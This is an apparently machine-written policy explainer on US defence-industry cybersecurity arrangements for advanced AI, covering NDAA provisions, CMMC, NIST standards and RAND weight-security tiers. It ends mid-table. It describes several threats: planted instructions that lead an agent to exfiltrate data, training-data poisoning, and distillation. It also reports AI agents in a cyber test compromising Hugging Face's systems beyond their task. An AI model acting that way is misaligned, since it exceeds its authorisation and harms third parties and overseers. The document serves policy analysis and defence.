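# Public-private cybersecurity forums for advanced AI systems in defence

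## What is being secured, against whom, and what these forums are

Public-private cybersecurity forums for advanced AI are standing or recurring arrangements in which a defence body and technology companies work together on the security of AI systems. They include advisory partnerships, exchanges for threat reports, and military exercises that companies support. They exist because armed forces now rely on general-purpose AI models that private companies train, host and protect.

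The United States has the fullest public record. On 31 August 2026, officials of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) announced that Grok and ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department's dependence on commercial AI extends well beyond the portal. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

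### Three problems under one name

People use "AI cybersecurity" for three different problems: protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, defending networks against attackers who use AI, and containing AI agents that act beyond their authorisation. A forum that works well on one problem may contribute little to the others.

The main theft concern is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage rules. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US defence policy law, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to protect weights, source code, training data and details of training methods. It also covers insider threats, counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data to change how the model behaves. Congress told the Pentagon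 to prioritise the "most highly capable" systems but set no technical threshold for that phrase. The duties apply only to systems the Pentagon acquires, so a model that a company is still training, with no military buyer yet, appears to fall outside them.

Attackers can exploit a frontier model without stealing its weights. Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google, which sells such models, told a House hearing in June that they remain hard to compromise directly, and that attackers instead target the software around them, such as the connectors that link a model to other programs (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). At the same hearing, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, described adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker "student" model on a stronger model's answers without having to break into any system. The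 student acquires the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards.

A rival that steals a military's AI model gains the same tools for planning, coding and intrusion, and can search its copy for inputs that make those tools fail. The owner cannot revoke that copy as it could a stolen password. Tampering instead makes the model unreliable while it remains in service, perhaps without anyone noticing. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which an insider or outsider poisons the training data and the model later departs from what its commanders intended. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, did not claim that this had happened to a military system.

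Attackers who use AI threaten every network, including networks with no AI on them. Joyce testified that Google had seen only one confirmed case of a group using an AI model to develop an attack on a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. That group was criminal, but she inferred that states were doing significant research of the same kind. She also described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to map the networks of Asian technology firms, and a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software exploits.

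Much of what armed forces could lose this way lies outside their own networks. Suppliers hold weapon designs and delivery schedules, and bases draw on civilian power and water. Meserole warned that small operators with weak defences, once not worth a skilled attacker's time, become worthwhile targets as automation reduces the effort an attack takes. Ordinary precautions still help. Nick Polk, who oversees federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker must first get into the network, the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported.

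Containment guards against harm that an AI system could cause without an attacker. An AI agent is a model that can run programs, change files or contact other systems with little supervision, and it can overstep its task while doing so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a route to serious harm separate from malicious misuse, and applies the concern to a company's internal development as well as to released products. On a classified network, such an agent could expose or alter files that its task did not require it to open. If it broke into a foreign system, the foreign government might reasonably assume the intrusion had been ordered. Congress has begun to address this risk. Apollo Research noted that a new Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI must assess whether humans can override the systems they command.

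The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, instead divided the field into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks in a draft guide of December 2025. The guide has no separate heading for agents that exceed their authorisation, although they may fall partly under the first. NIST was still reviewing comments in November 2026, and it has now replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" on its *Cyber SI Profile* page.

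In practice the problems overlap. Meserole described a "lethal trifecta" in which one agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions in that content may then get the data out, so a containment failure can lead to theft.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated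 network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. In AISI's May tests, a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

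Observers disagree on whether this was a jump. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. AISI left open whether this was a new trend or a single leap. Meserole told Congress that the latest models were on trend and should have surprised nobody. But his main numerical forecast came from a software engineering test, so AISI's direct measurements are probably the better guide to cyber skills. The pace matters more for planning a forum than whether there was a jump. AISI's measure grows almost threefold in a year at the November rate and almost sixfold at the February rate, which is a problem for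 a working group that needs a year to agree on guidance.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. These targets are harder than AISI's undefended simulation, but OpenAI graded its own model. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

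The containment problem is also no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and then paused some training for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) identified the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as the two developments that had added urgency to the company's safety work.

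Later that month, more than 100 companies signed an open letter about a closing "defenders' window", the period when AI can still help defenders fix old flaws before attackers exploit them at scale. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) lists CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the signatories. Both sell cyber defence, so the letter is weaker evidence of urgency than AISI's tests.

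### Why a defence ministry cannot do this alone

Frontier developers hold the weights, the computers that run them and the usage logs, which record who asked a model for what. An October 2026 proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand suggests how much of this the Pentagon cannot count on seeing. Their bill, which is not law, would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent reported. They would have to disclose who has access to the weights, report theft of weights within 72 hours, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material. Individual contracts may already require some of this, but the senators evidently thought a general duty was missing. The 72 hours would run from discovery, so the deadline would not have shortened the week that the developer itself took to notice the incident in the Hugging Face case.

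Developers also control how a model behaves for its users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate activity, including long-running agent tasks, and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A military team that defends its networks with a commercial model would want to agree with the company beforehand on how the safeguards will treat its work.

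Owning more computers would only partly reduce the government's dependence, because it would still need someone else's model weights to run on them. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported in November 2026 that the administration had asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Congress had not enacted this request.

The state holds intelligence about foreign spies and hackers that companies cannot collect. Congress has told the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency for signals intelligence and the security of classified systems, to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The state also has the legal power to prosecute, impose sanctions,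 write security terms into contracts and answer an attack with force.

Officials differ on how to divide responsibility between government and companies. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, said in May that companies might take over parts of the military's cyber mission while other parts must stay with a "warfighter", MeriTalk reported. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, stressed that companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their own models (quoted in Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

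### The kinds of forum

The forums differ in who convenes them, whether they are permanent, whether they can impose binding obligations, and what their members exchange. The arrangements of 2025 and 2026 fall into roughly five kinds by these criteria.

- Consultation partnerships. A defence ministry convenes companies to advise on rules, and the arrangement may end once the rules exist. Members exchange drafts and technical advice. Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to seek this kind of help through a "new or existing mechanism", and section 1621 of the Senate's 2025 bill proposed a dedicated partnership. The talks bind nobody, although the ministry can afterwards turn the results into contract terms.
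- Coordination groups and task forces. Officials convene these to align the work of several offices, for a fixed term or indefinitely. Plans and assignments pass between the members. Any power to bind comes from the law or order behind the group, and companies may be members, advisers or absent.
- Clearinghouses. A government sets up a standing exchange for threat information. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created one known as Gold Eagle, Otto reported. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. To compel a company, the government generally needs a statute or a contract.
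- Testing arrangements. A company gives a government agency access to a model, often before release, and the agency examines what it can do. The same June order, number 14409, provides for testing by the NSA, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such an arrangement lasts as long as the order and the companies' consent.
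- Exercise series. A military organisation convenes a recurring event, and participants share tools and experience without taking on obligations. In the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, which NATO's cyber defence centre organised, participants built and ran AI agents with OpenAI's tools, as OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes.

Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum fall just outside this list. The Forum is permanent, and its members have signed a voluntary agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities, but no defence body belongs to it. Meserole, who runs the Forum, urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before building new ones because trusted relationships work faster. He has an interest in this argument, but it is still plausible for urgent warnings, and less so for rules that companies would rather avoid.

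### How a provision of the defence bill becomes law

Many American forums begin as a few paragraphs in a draft NDAA, and their legal force depends on how far the draft has progressed through Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process describes the usual steps. Work starts around February with the president's budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and each then amends and approves its own bill, the Senate committee mostly in closed session. Each full chamber can make further changes. Both must pass an identical text before it goes to the president, so members of the two committees negotiate a compromise, traditionally in a conference committee. They sometimes use a less formal process, as they did for fiscal 2025, when they agreed the text between themselves and attached it to an unrelated bill.

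The negotiators often drop provisions. They publish a joint explanatory statement with a section for "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", according to the companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the bill. Committees also give officials instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. These instructions have no legal force, but agencies generally follow them. The NDAA doesn't provide money, which Congress appropriates through separate laws.

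Section 1513 became law on 18 December 2025, but its new security practices do not bind contractors until the Pentagon amends its procurement regulations or takes similar action.

The fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill was unfinished in mid-November 2026. The full House had passed its version by October, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed negotiation and final passage among the remaining tasks, with Democrats due to take over both chambers in the next Congress. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the bill and the defence spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading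 For Resolution On Similar Timeline*).

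## What Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up, and by when

In October 2025 the Senate voted to create a dedicated partnership between the Pentagon and companies on the security of advanced AI. Section 1513, which Congress enacted that December, only requires the Pentagon to seek companies' help in writing a security framework and does not mention such a partnership.

### The partnership in the Senate bill

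Section 1621 of S. 2296, the Senate's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2026, would have created a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Three months earlier, Friedman's *Senate bill features strategy on protecting defense critical infrastructure from cyberattacks* (2025) had described the partnership as a way to address cyber threats from AI.

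These descriptions imply different memberships. To protect models from theft, the Pentagon needs the developers that hold the weights and the cloud companies that host them. To defend against attackers who use AI, it would also need network operators and security firms, many of which build no AI. Friedman described the committee's text and GovWin IQ described the version that the full Senate passed, so GovWin IQ's account is the better guide to what senators voted for.

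The Senate Armed Services Committee approved S. 2296 by 26 votes to 1 in a closed session on 9 July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. When the full Senate took up the bill in September, Senator Roger Wicker offered a replacement text based on the committee's version, with further provisions. Senators then considered dozens of amendments. LegisLetter's *S. 2296* records that the Senate passed the bill by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October, and that the House received it in November but held it "at the desk", without sending it to a committee. S. 2296 went no further, and the text that the two chambers negotiated became Public Law 119-60 on 18 December through a different bill.

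Each version of the bill has its own numbering, so provisions are easier to trace by subject than by section number. Section 1513 of the House bill dealt with telecommunications contracts, while section 1513 of the enacted law deals with AI security. GovWin IQ listed a separate Senate provision, section 1627, on physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for AI systems. The enacted section 1513 has almost exactly that title, so it probably descends from section 1627.

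If so, the consultation clause in section 1513 did not begin as a rewrite of section 1621. The Senate bill contained both a partnership and procurement requirements, which suggests that its drafters did not see one as a substitute for the other. GovWin IQ's list of House cyber provisions includes no similar partnership, so the Senate's negotiators probably had to persuade the House's negotiators to accept one. They may have decided that the consultation clause was enough. The similar titles don't show whether they did, since negotiators can move an idea from one section to another without changing either heading.

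### What a duty to consult leaves open

In section 1513(c), the one-sentence clause that became law, the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to "seek to collaborate with industry and academia" on the security framework, through a consultation process that uses a new or existing mechanism for public-private partnerships. The words "seek to" mean that the Secretary must try, but the Pentagon would still have complied if companies declined.

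The clause names no official below the Secretary to run the consultation and sets no membership, meeting schedule or end date. The section's definitions cover AI, the technology that the Pentagon acquires and the contractors that supply it, but not "public-private partnership", so either an existing industry working group or a new body with permanent staff might qualify.

The duty to consult also applies only to the framework in subsection (a), which describes the security practices the Pentagon wants. It does not extend to subsection (b), which requires the Pentagon to turn those practices into contract obligations. A company could therefore help shape a practice but have no assured role, under this section, in deciding how its contract will enforce it.

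Companies nevertheless have a strong reason to take part early. When the Pentagon writes the contract requirements, it must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment. Developers know the most about that harm, and they gain if the Pentagon overestimates it. Academic researchers could challenge the estimates, but they would need figures that companies usually keep private. Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish what participants tell it, so outsiders may be unable to see whose estimate the Pentagon used.

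This loose arrangement has advantages for drafting a framework. The Pentagon can begin with companies it already talks to and bring in others as the technology changes. A body with a membership fixed in statute could spend months on appointments, and its mission might be out of date by the time it met. The arrangement is weaker once the framework is complete. If a developer discovers a new way of stealing model weights a year later, Section 1513(c) provides no standing group for it to alert, although the framework itself must cover incident reporting. A named partnership could have continued to receive such reports if Congress had given it ongoing work.

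### Deadlines and the bodies inside the Pentagon

Congress set a firmer deadline for the Pentagon's own cybersecurity policy for AI than for the rules that will bind contractors. According to Legis1's summary, Section 1512 of the same law requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all of the department's AI and machine-learning systems within 180 days of enactment. The policy must address dangers such as data poisoning and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards). Section 1513, which covers the contractor rules, sets a 180-day deadline only for a progress report.

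| Duty | Provision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy for the Pentagon's AI systems | Section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on that policy | Section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Update to the congressional defence committees on the security framework and contract rules | Section 1513(e) | 16 June 2026 |
| Security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires | Section 1513(a) | None in the section |
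| Contract rules that apply the framework | Section 1513(b) | None in the section |

The Pentagon could therefore have met the June deadline in section 1513 by reporting that the framework was still in draft. Officials choose the timelines, milestones and measures of progress that the framework must contain. This gives the Pentagon time to consult properly, but companies cannot tell from the statute when new obligations will arrive, which a developer would want to know when planning a data centre or hiring security staff.

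Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon has complied, because section 1513 requires it to send the update to the congressional defence committees but not to publish it. The section also sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so Congress would have to press officials at hearings or write a stricter requirement into a later law.

The October 2026 bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would add reporting duties, although the section 1513 framework must already cover incident reporting. The senators may have thought that the framework was taking too long to reach contracts, or that the resulting contract terms would be too weak. The bill is only indirect evidence about the framework's progress and does not show that the Pentagon missed a deadline.

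The law also requires the Secretary, in Section 1533, to establish a cross-functional team for AI model assessment and oversight, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. The team is led by the department's chief AI official and draws on several parts of the department. It must follow the rules Congress set for such teams in the defence act for fiscal 2017. It must also create a standard framework for assessing, governing and approving models as the Pentagon develops, tests and deploys them, as GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* explains.

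This team could affect companies more directly than a consultation partnership would. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists assessing risks from third-party models as a purpose of the law's new committees. If the team decides what evidence a model needs for approval, a developer will have to produce that evidence whether or not it joined any discussion of security standards. The Pentagon should connect the two efforts so that a company doesn't have to prove the same protections twice, once under the model assessment framework and again under its contract.

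Section 1534 adds a task force to develop and coordinate digital sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can train and try out AI systems. Sandboxes are convenient for developers and, if the isolation holds, can also limit the damage from an agent that exceeds its task.

Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, which has a longer horizon and is meant to prepare the department for advanced AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. According to LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. As the department's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer, they can settle disputes between offices.

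Congress did not define AGI, the committee's subject, in the final law, although an earlier version had included a definition (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Without a definition, the committee can discuss a model's consequences without first arguing about whether it qualifies as AGI. The co-chairs can also treat the most difficult questions as belonging to some future system.

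The assessment team and the Steering Committee give companies a clearer idea of who will make decisions about AI, but neither substitutes for the Senate's partnership, because officials lead both and both work for the department. Section 1513(c) is still the provision that directs the Pentagon to involve companies in writing security rules.

### The proposed Cyber Command roadmap

A separate Senate proposal, *S. 2606* (2025), is much more specific about how cooperation with industry should work. Senator Mike Rounds introduced it on 31 July 2025. It would require the commander of US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, to complete a roadmap for industry collaboration by 1 August 2026. Its dates would be binding only if Congress enacted them.

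The bill deals with AI as a tool for offensive and defensive cyber operations, whereas the section 1621 partnership was meant to protect AI systems themselves. The same developers might take part in both, but a company may be glad to discuss how to keep spies away from its model weights and much less willing to help build tools for attacking foreign networks.

Cyber Command would have to prepare the roadmap in coordination with five other parts of the Pentagon:

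- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer;
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research;
- the under secretary responsible for research and engineering;
- the under secretary responsible for acquisition;
- the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

The roadmap would then provide for bringing US commercial AI developers, cybersecurity experts and federal offices together to exchange information. Companies have no formal role in writing the roadmap, although Cyber Command could consult them.

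Rounds's text also covers practical obstacles that section 1513(c) does not mention. The roadmap would have to identify suitable kinds of contract, state what security clearances industry partners need and estimate the resources needed to provide them. Clearances could determine how useful a forum is, because an engineer without one can comment on a draft standard but generally cannot see the classified intelligence behind it. Cyber Command would also have to explain how a successful prototype would reach operational use, what computing infrastructure the work would need and how much that infrastructure would cost.

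The bill would require Cyber Command to assess whether the work needs a new centre or could fit into an existing organisation. Section 1513(c) gives the Pentagon a similar choice but does not require it to compare the options. Under S. 2606, Cyber Command would also have to brief the congressional defence committees on the roadmap by 1 November 2026. Further briefings would follow at least once a year from the submission of the president's fiscal 2028 budget until the end of 2030.

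### Proposals for fiscal 2027

WilmerHale noted that negotiators had left some notable AI and cyber provisions out of the 2025 law, and it expected Congress to revisit them. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft for the next defence bill proposed reviewing and realigning the Pentagon's cybersecurity responsibilities, creating a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, and setting up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

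A realignment could change which office companies deal with, so the Pentagon might have to move a consultation it had only just begun. The rapid deployment framework could also conflict with section 1533, because the assessment team needs time to examine a model, while commanders will want new models before rivals have them. Congress can reconcile these aims by specifying which checks must come before deployment and which can follow.

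These were proposals in a subcommittee's text, and the duties in the 2025 law stand until Congress enacts a replacement.

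## How military and commercial security standards are combined

In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to base its AI security framework largely on existing rules. Most contractors would start from standards that civilian agencies and the defence industry use. Companies with the most capable models would have to provide protection close to what the government gives its own most sensitive systems. However, the existing contractor rules mostly protect the government's information, and a stolen AI model usually belongs to the company.

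### What the framework must contain

The U.S. Congress listed seven subjects as a minimum:

- risks from the department's own workforce, including insiders;
- staff training in AI security;
- supply chains;
- tampering by adversaries;
- accidental exposure or theft of AI systems and data;
- the daily management of security, such as continuous monitoring and incident reporting;
- an evaluation of commercial platforms for monitoring AI systems.

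The final item requires the Pentagon to examine products that companies already sell, so the framework can include commercial practices even where no formal standard exists.

Protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy harm that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. Theft and tampering can cause different amounts of harm for the same system. A spy gains nothing by stealing an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, but an altered copy inside a targeting system could get people killed. For a closed frontier model that only drafts office memos, theft is the greater danger, because a rival would value the weights whatever the Pentagon used them for. A sensible framework would score theft and tampering separately, although Congress did not require this.

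The Pentagon must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on the Special Publication (SP) 800 series, NIST's main library of cybersecurity guidance, and implement the framework as an extension of its own schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' cybersecurity. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads this as a direction to incorporate the framework into CMMC. That is the most likely outcome, but the feasibility wording would let the Pentagon put some AI requirements elsewhere if CMMC proved unsuitable.

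The Pentagon must use risk assessments and threat reporting to decide which highly capable systems to prioritise, so it has to consider intelligence about what foreign services are targeting as well as test scores. If a hostile service were already trying to break into one company, that company's model could rank above a slightly stronger one. For the highest-priority systems, contractors must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work.

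Congress also told the Pentagon to design the extra requirements for all its software where feasible, with special components for highly capable AI where needed. This spares companies a separate set of rules for each technology. The approach works well for controls such as staff vetting but less well for AI-specific ones, such as checks for poisoned training data, which have no equivalent in payroll software.

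The contract rules that make these practices binding, normally part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, should be narrowly tailored and vary with what a company does. A firm that only stores a model's weights would need strong locks and access controls. A firm that trains the model would also have to show where its data came from and who could change it.

### What CMMC and the NIST standards protect

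CMMC applies to companies that hold certain kinds of government information. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for protecting federal contract information, which is non-public material that the government provides or a company produces under a contract. Level 2 has 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, a more sensitive category that includes many weapon drawings. These requirements all come from NIST's SP 800-171 and cover areas such as who can log in, what the company records and how it responds to an intrusion. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172 for work that skilled and persistent attackers are likely to target.

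A developer's weights normally fall into neither category, because the developer made them with its own data and money. The developer could pass a Level 2 assessment on the network where it keeps Pentagon documents while storing its weights on another network that the assessor never examines. The weights of a model fine-tuned on controlled documents are harder to classify. Users can sometimes get a model to reproduce text from its training data, so an assessor might reasonably treat those weights as containing the documents.

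SP 800-171 also concentrates on confidentiality, whereas data poisoning damages a model's integrity. A company could keep every file secret and still train on corrupted data. CMMC also exempts purchases consisting only of off-the-shelf commercial products, and some standard AI products might qualify.

Civilian procurement rules also focus mainly on data. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a clause that took effect in October for language models bought by the General Services Administration, the civilian purchasing agency. A contractor must pass certain duties on to its subcontractors and report incidents and changes to the model, even if another company controls the model. In this respect, the clause reaches further into the AI supply chain than CMMC. But it applies only when government data goes into the model or comes out of it, and it excludes certain internal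 systems that the contractor will not deliver to the government.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls for federal systems, is much broader than either scheme. An agency picks a starting set based on how serious a failure would be, then adjusts it. The controls protect a file of model weights about as well as any other valuable file. But NIST wrote them for information systems in general, so they give little specific help against distillation, in which a rival learns from a model's answers, or against an agent that uses its legitimate access for the wrong purpose.

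NIST's SP 800-218A, published in 2024, recommends practices for developing generative AI, including protecting weights and training data from unauthorised access and changes. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adjusted for one kind of system so that each organisation doesn't have to work through the whole catalogue. The five planned overlays cover using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The developer overlay is the closest match to the problem in section 1513. NIST cannot make a private company adopt it, but the Pentagon could require it in a contract.

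Federal News Network's *DoD CIO developing guidance for securing AI systems, data* (2024) reports that the Pentagon already had its own overlay for training data, inputs, outputs and the models themselves. David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, said his team had written it, but admitted that it was "a little bit more vague" than the department's other overlays, which give detailed instructions. Vague guidance can help engineers think about a new technology, but it is a weak basis for a contract, because both sides need to agree on what counts as a breach.

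The Pentagon has since set firmer conditions for at least one use of AI. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers AI that helps to write software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For proprietary software, Pentagon offices may use only AI services that have formal security approval and whose makers followed the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. The provider must agree by contract not to train outside models on government data or prompts, and must let designated authorities audit the service's use. The Pentagon can therefore already impose some AI security conditions without waiting for the section 1513 framework, though these terms again protect government data more directly than model weights.

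### The strictest tier

The phrase "similar to" gives the Pentagon wide discretion. On a classified network, staff hold clearances, equipment sits in controlled rooms, and there are few outside connections. At a frontier developer, researchers handle model weights every day, and the company's computers may serve millions of customers over the internet. Copying all the classified controls would mean rebuilding much of the company. The Pentagon could instead seek the same degree of protection by different means, such as letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

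The two sets of rules share much of their terminology because the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems, selects controls largely from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. A company that already bases its security on the catalogue would therefore recognise many of the stricter requirements. The larger changes would probably involve staff and buildings, since reconfiguring a server is much faster than obtaining clearances for a research team.

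The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had already tried to define tiers specifically for weights. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) catalogued 38 ways of attacking them and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
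| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level cyber organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

RAND's recommendations included gathering all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and limiting how much data can physically leave the machines. The last measure works because the weights are far larger than the text of the model's answers. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each occupies about two terabytes, so a low-bandwidth connection can carry the answers while making it very slow to copy the model. RAND thought that protection against the most capable states would need years of further investment.

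RAND judged security by which attackers would fail, whereas Congress used a class of government systems as the benchmark. A company can meet the congressional test by matching those systems' protections without knowing whether they would stop a determined state. Government security is also an imperfect benchmark. Federal News Network reported that an intrusion around 2022 had compromised about six terabytes of Pentagon data, three times the size of the trillion-parameter model, though the affected systems may not have counted as national security systems. The Pentagon would do better to use RAND's approach as a check, by specifying which attackers each tier should defeat and then testing whether it does.

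A later Senate proposal combines security tiers with advice on insider threats. Section 1634 of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), the Senate committee's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, would have the Secretary issue voluntary guidance for large AI contractors within 180 days of enactment. The guidance would group jobs, systems and kinds of access by sensitivity and suggest the strictest measures for the most sensitive. It would focus mainly on threats from highly capable states. The Secretary would also have to assess the risks within a year and use the findings to revise the guidance, which suits a field where methods of attack change quickly.

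Section 6601 of the law already in force governs the NSA's guidance on protecting AI from hostile states, work that Lawfare says falls to the agency's AI Security Center. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to do the following:

- find vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage;
- identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a hostile state catch up, or give it a way to compromise AI systems;
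- set out strategies for detecting, resisting and recovering from attacks.

The second task could draw attention to information a security team might overlook. For example, a short document about why a training run failed might save a rival months of work even though it contains no weights. The NSA is well placed to judge this because it can compare what a company holds with what foreign services are trying to collect.

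Section 6601 reaches further than the procurement framework because it covers advanced AI whether or not the Pentagon has bought it. It is also much weaker, since companies may choose whether to work with the NSA and whether to follow its advice, and the section sets no deadline. The director may publish classified or unclassified guidance and decides who receives it. Classified guidance could describe real attacks in detail but would reach only engineers with clearances. The Pentagon could make the NSA's main recommendations binding on some companies by adding them to the section 1513 framework, though Congress did not tell it to do so.

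### A hypothetical developer with two models

Suppose a developer runs a model for the Pentagon and keeps a stronger, unreleased model on the same computing cluster. The Pentagon's contract covers only the first model. This situation is plausible because a developer needs to train its next model while customers use the current one.

Section 1513 defines a "covered entity" as one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. The developer qualifies because it hosts the model that the Pentagon uses. The framework applies only to the company's covered technology, not to everything it owns. Covered technology means an AI system that the Pentagon has acquired and the associated components used in developing and deploying it. These include the weights, code, data, training methods and the software used to evaluate whether the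 system is trustworthy.

The framework therefore requires the developer to protect the contracted model's weights but not those of the stronger, unreleased model, at least if the two models are unrelated. Theft of the unreleased model would do more damage than theft of the contracted one.

A developer's unreleased model is often related to the contracted one, which affects what is covered. If both came from the same training code, that code is covered because it helped to produce the contracted model. If the unreleased model wrote some of the contracted model's training data, that data is covered too. The developer might also use the stronger, unreleased model to test the contracted one for dangerous behaviour. The Pentagon could then argue that the unreleased model is evaluation software, or at least an associated component. The developer would probably reply that Congress meant testing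 tools, not an entire frontier model. The definition supports either reading, so the parties would be wise to settle the point in the contract.

The table applies each set of rules to the simplest version of the case, in which the models share training code but the unreleased one was not used to make or test the other.

| What the developer holds | CMMC | Section 1513 framework | Section 6601 guidance |
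|---|---|---|---|
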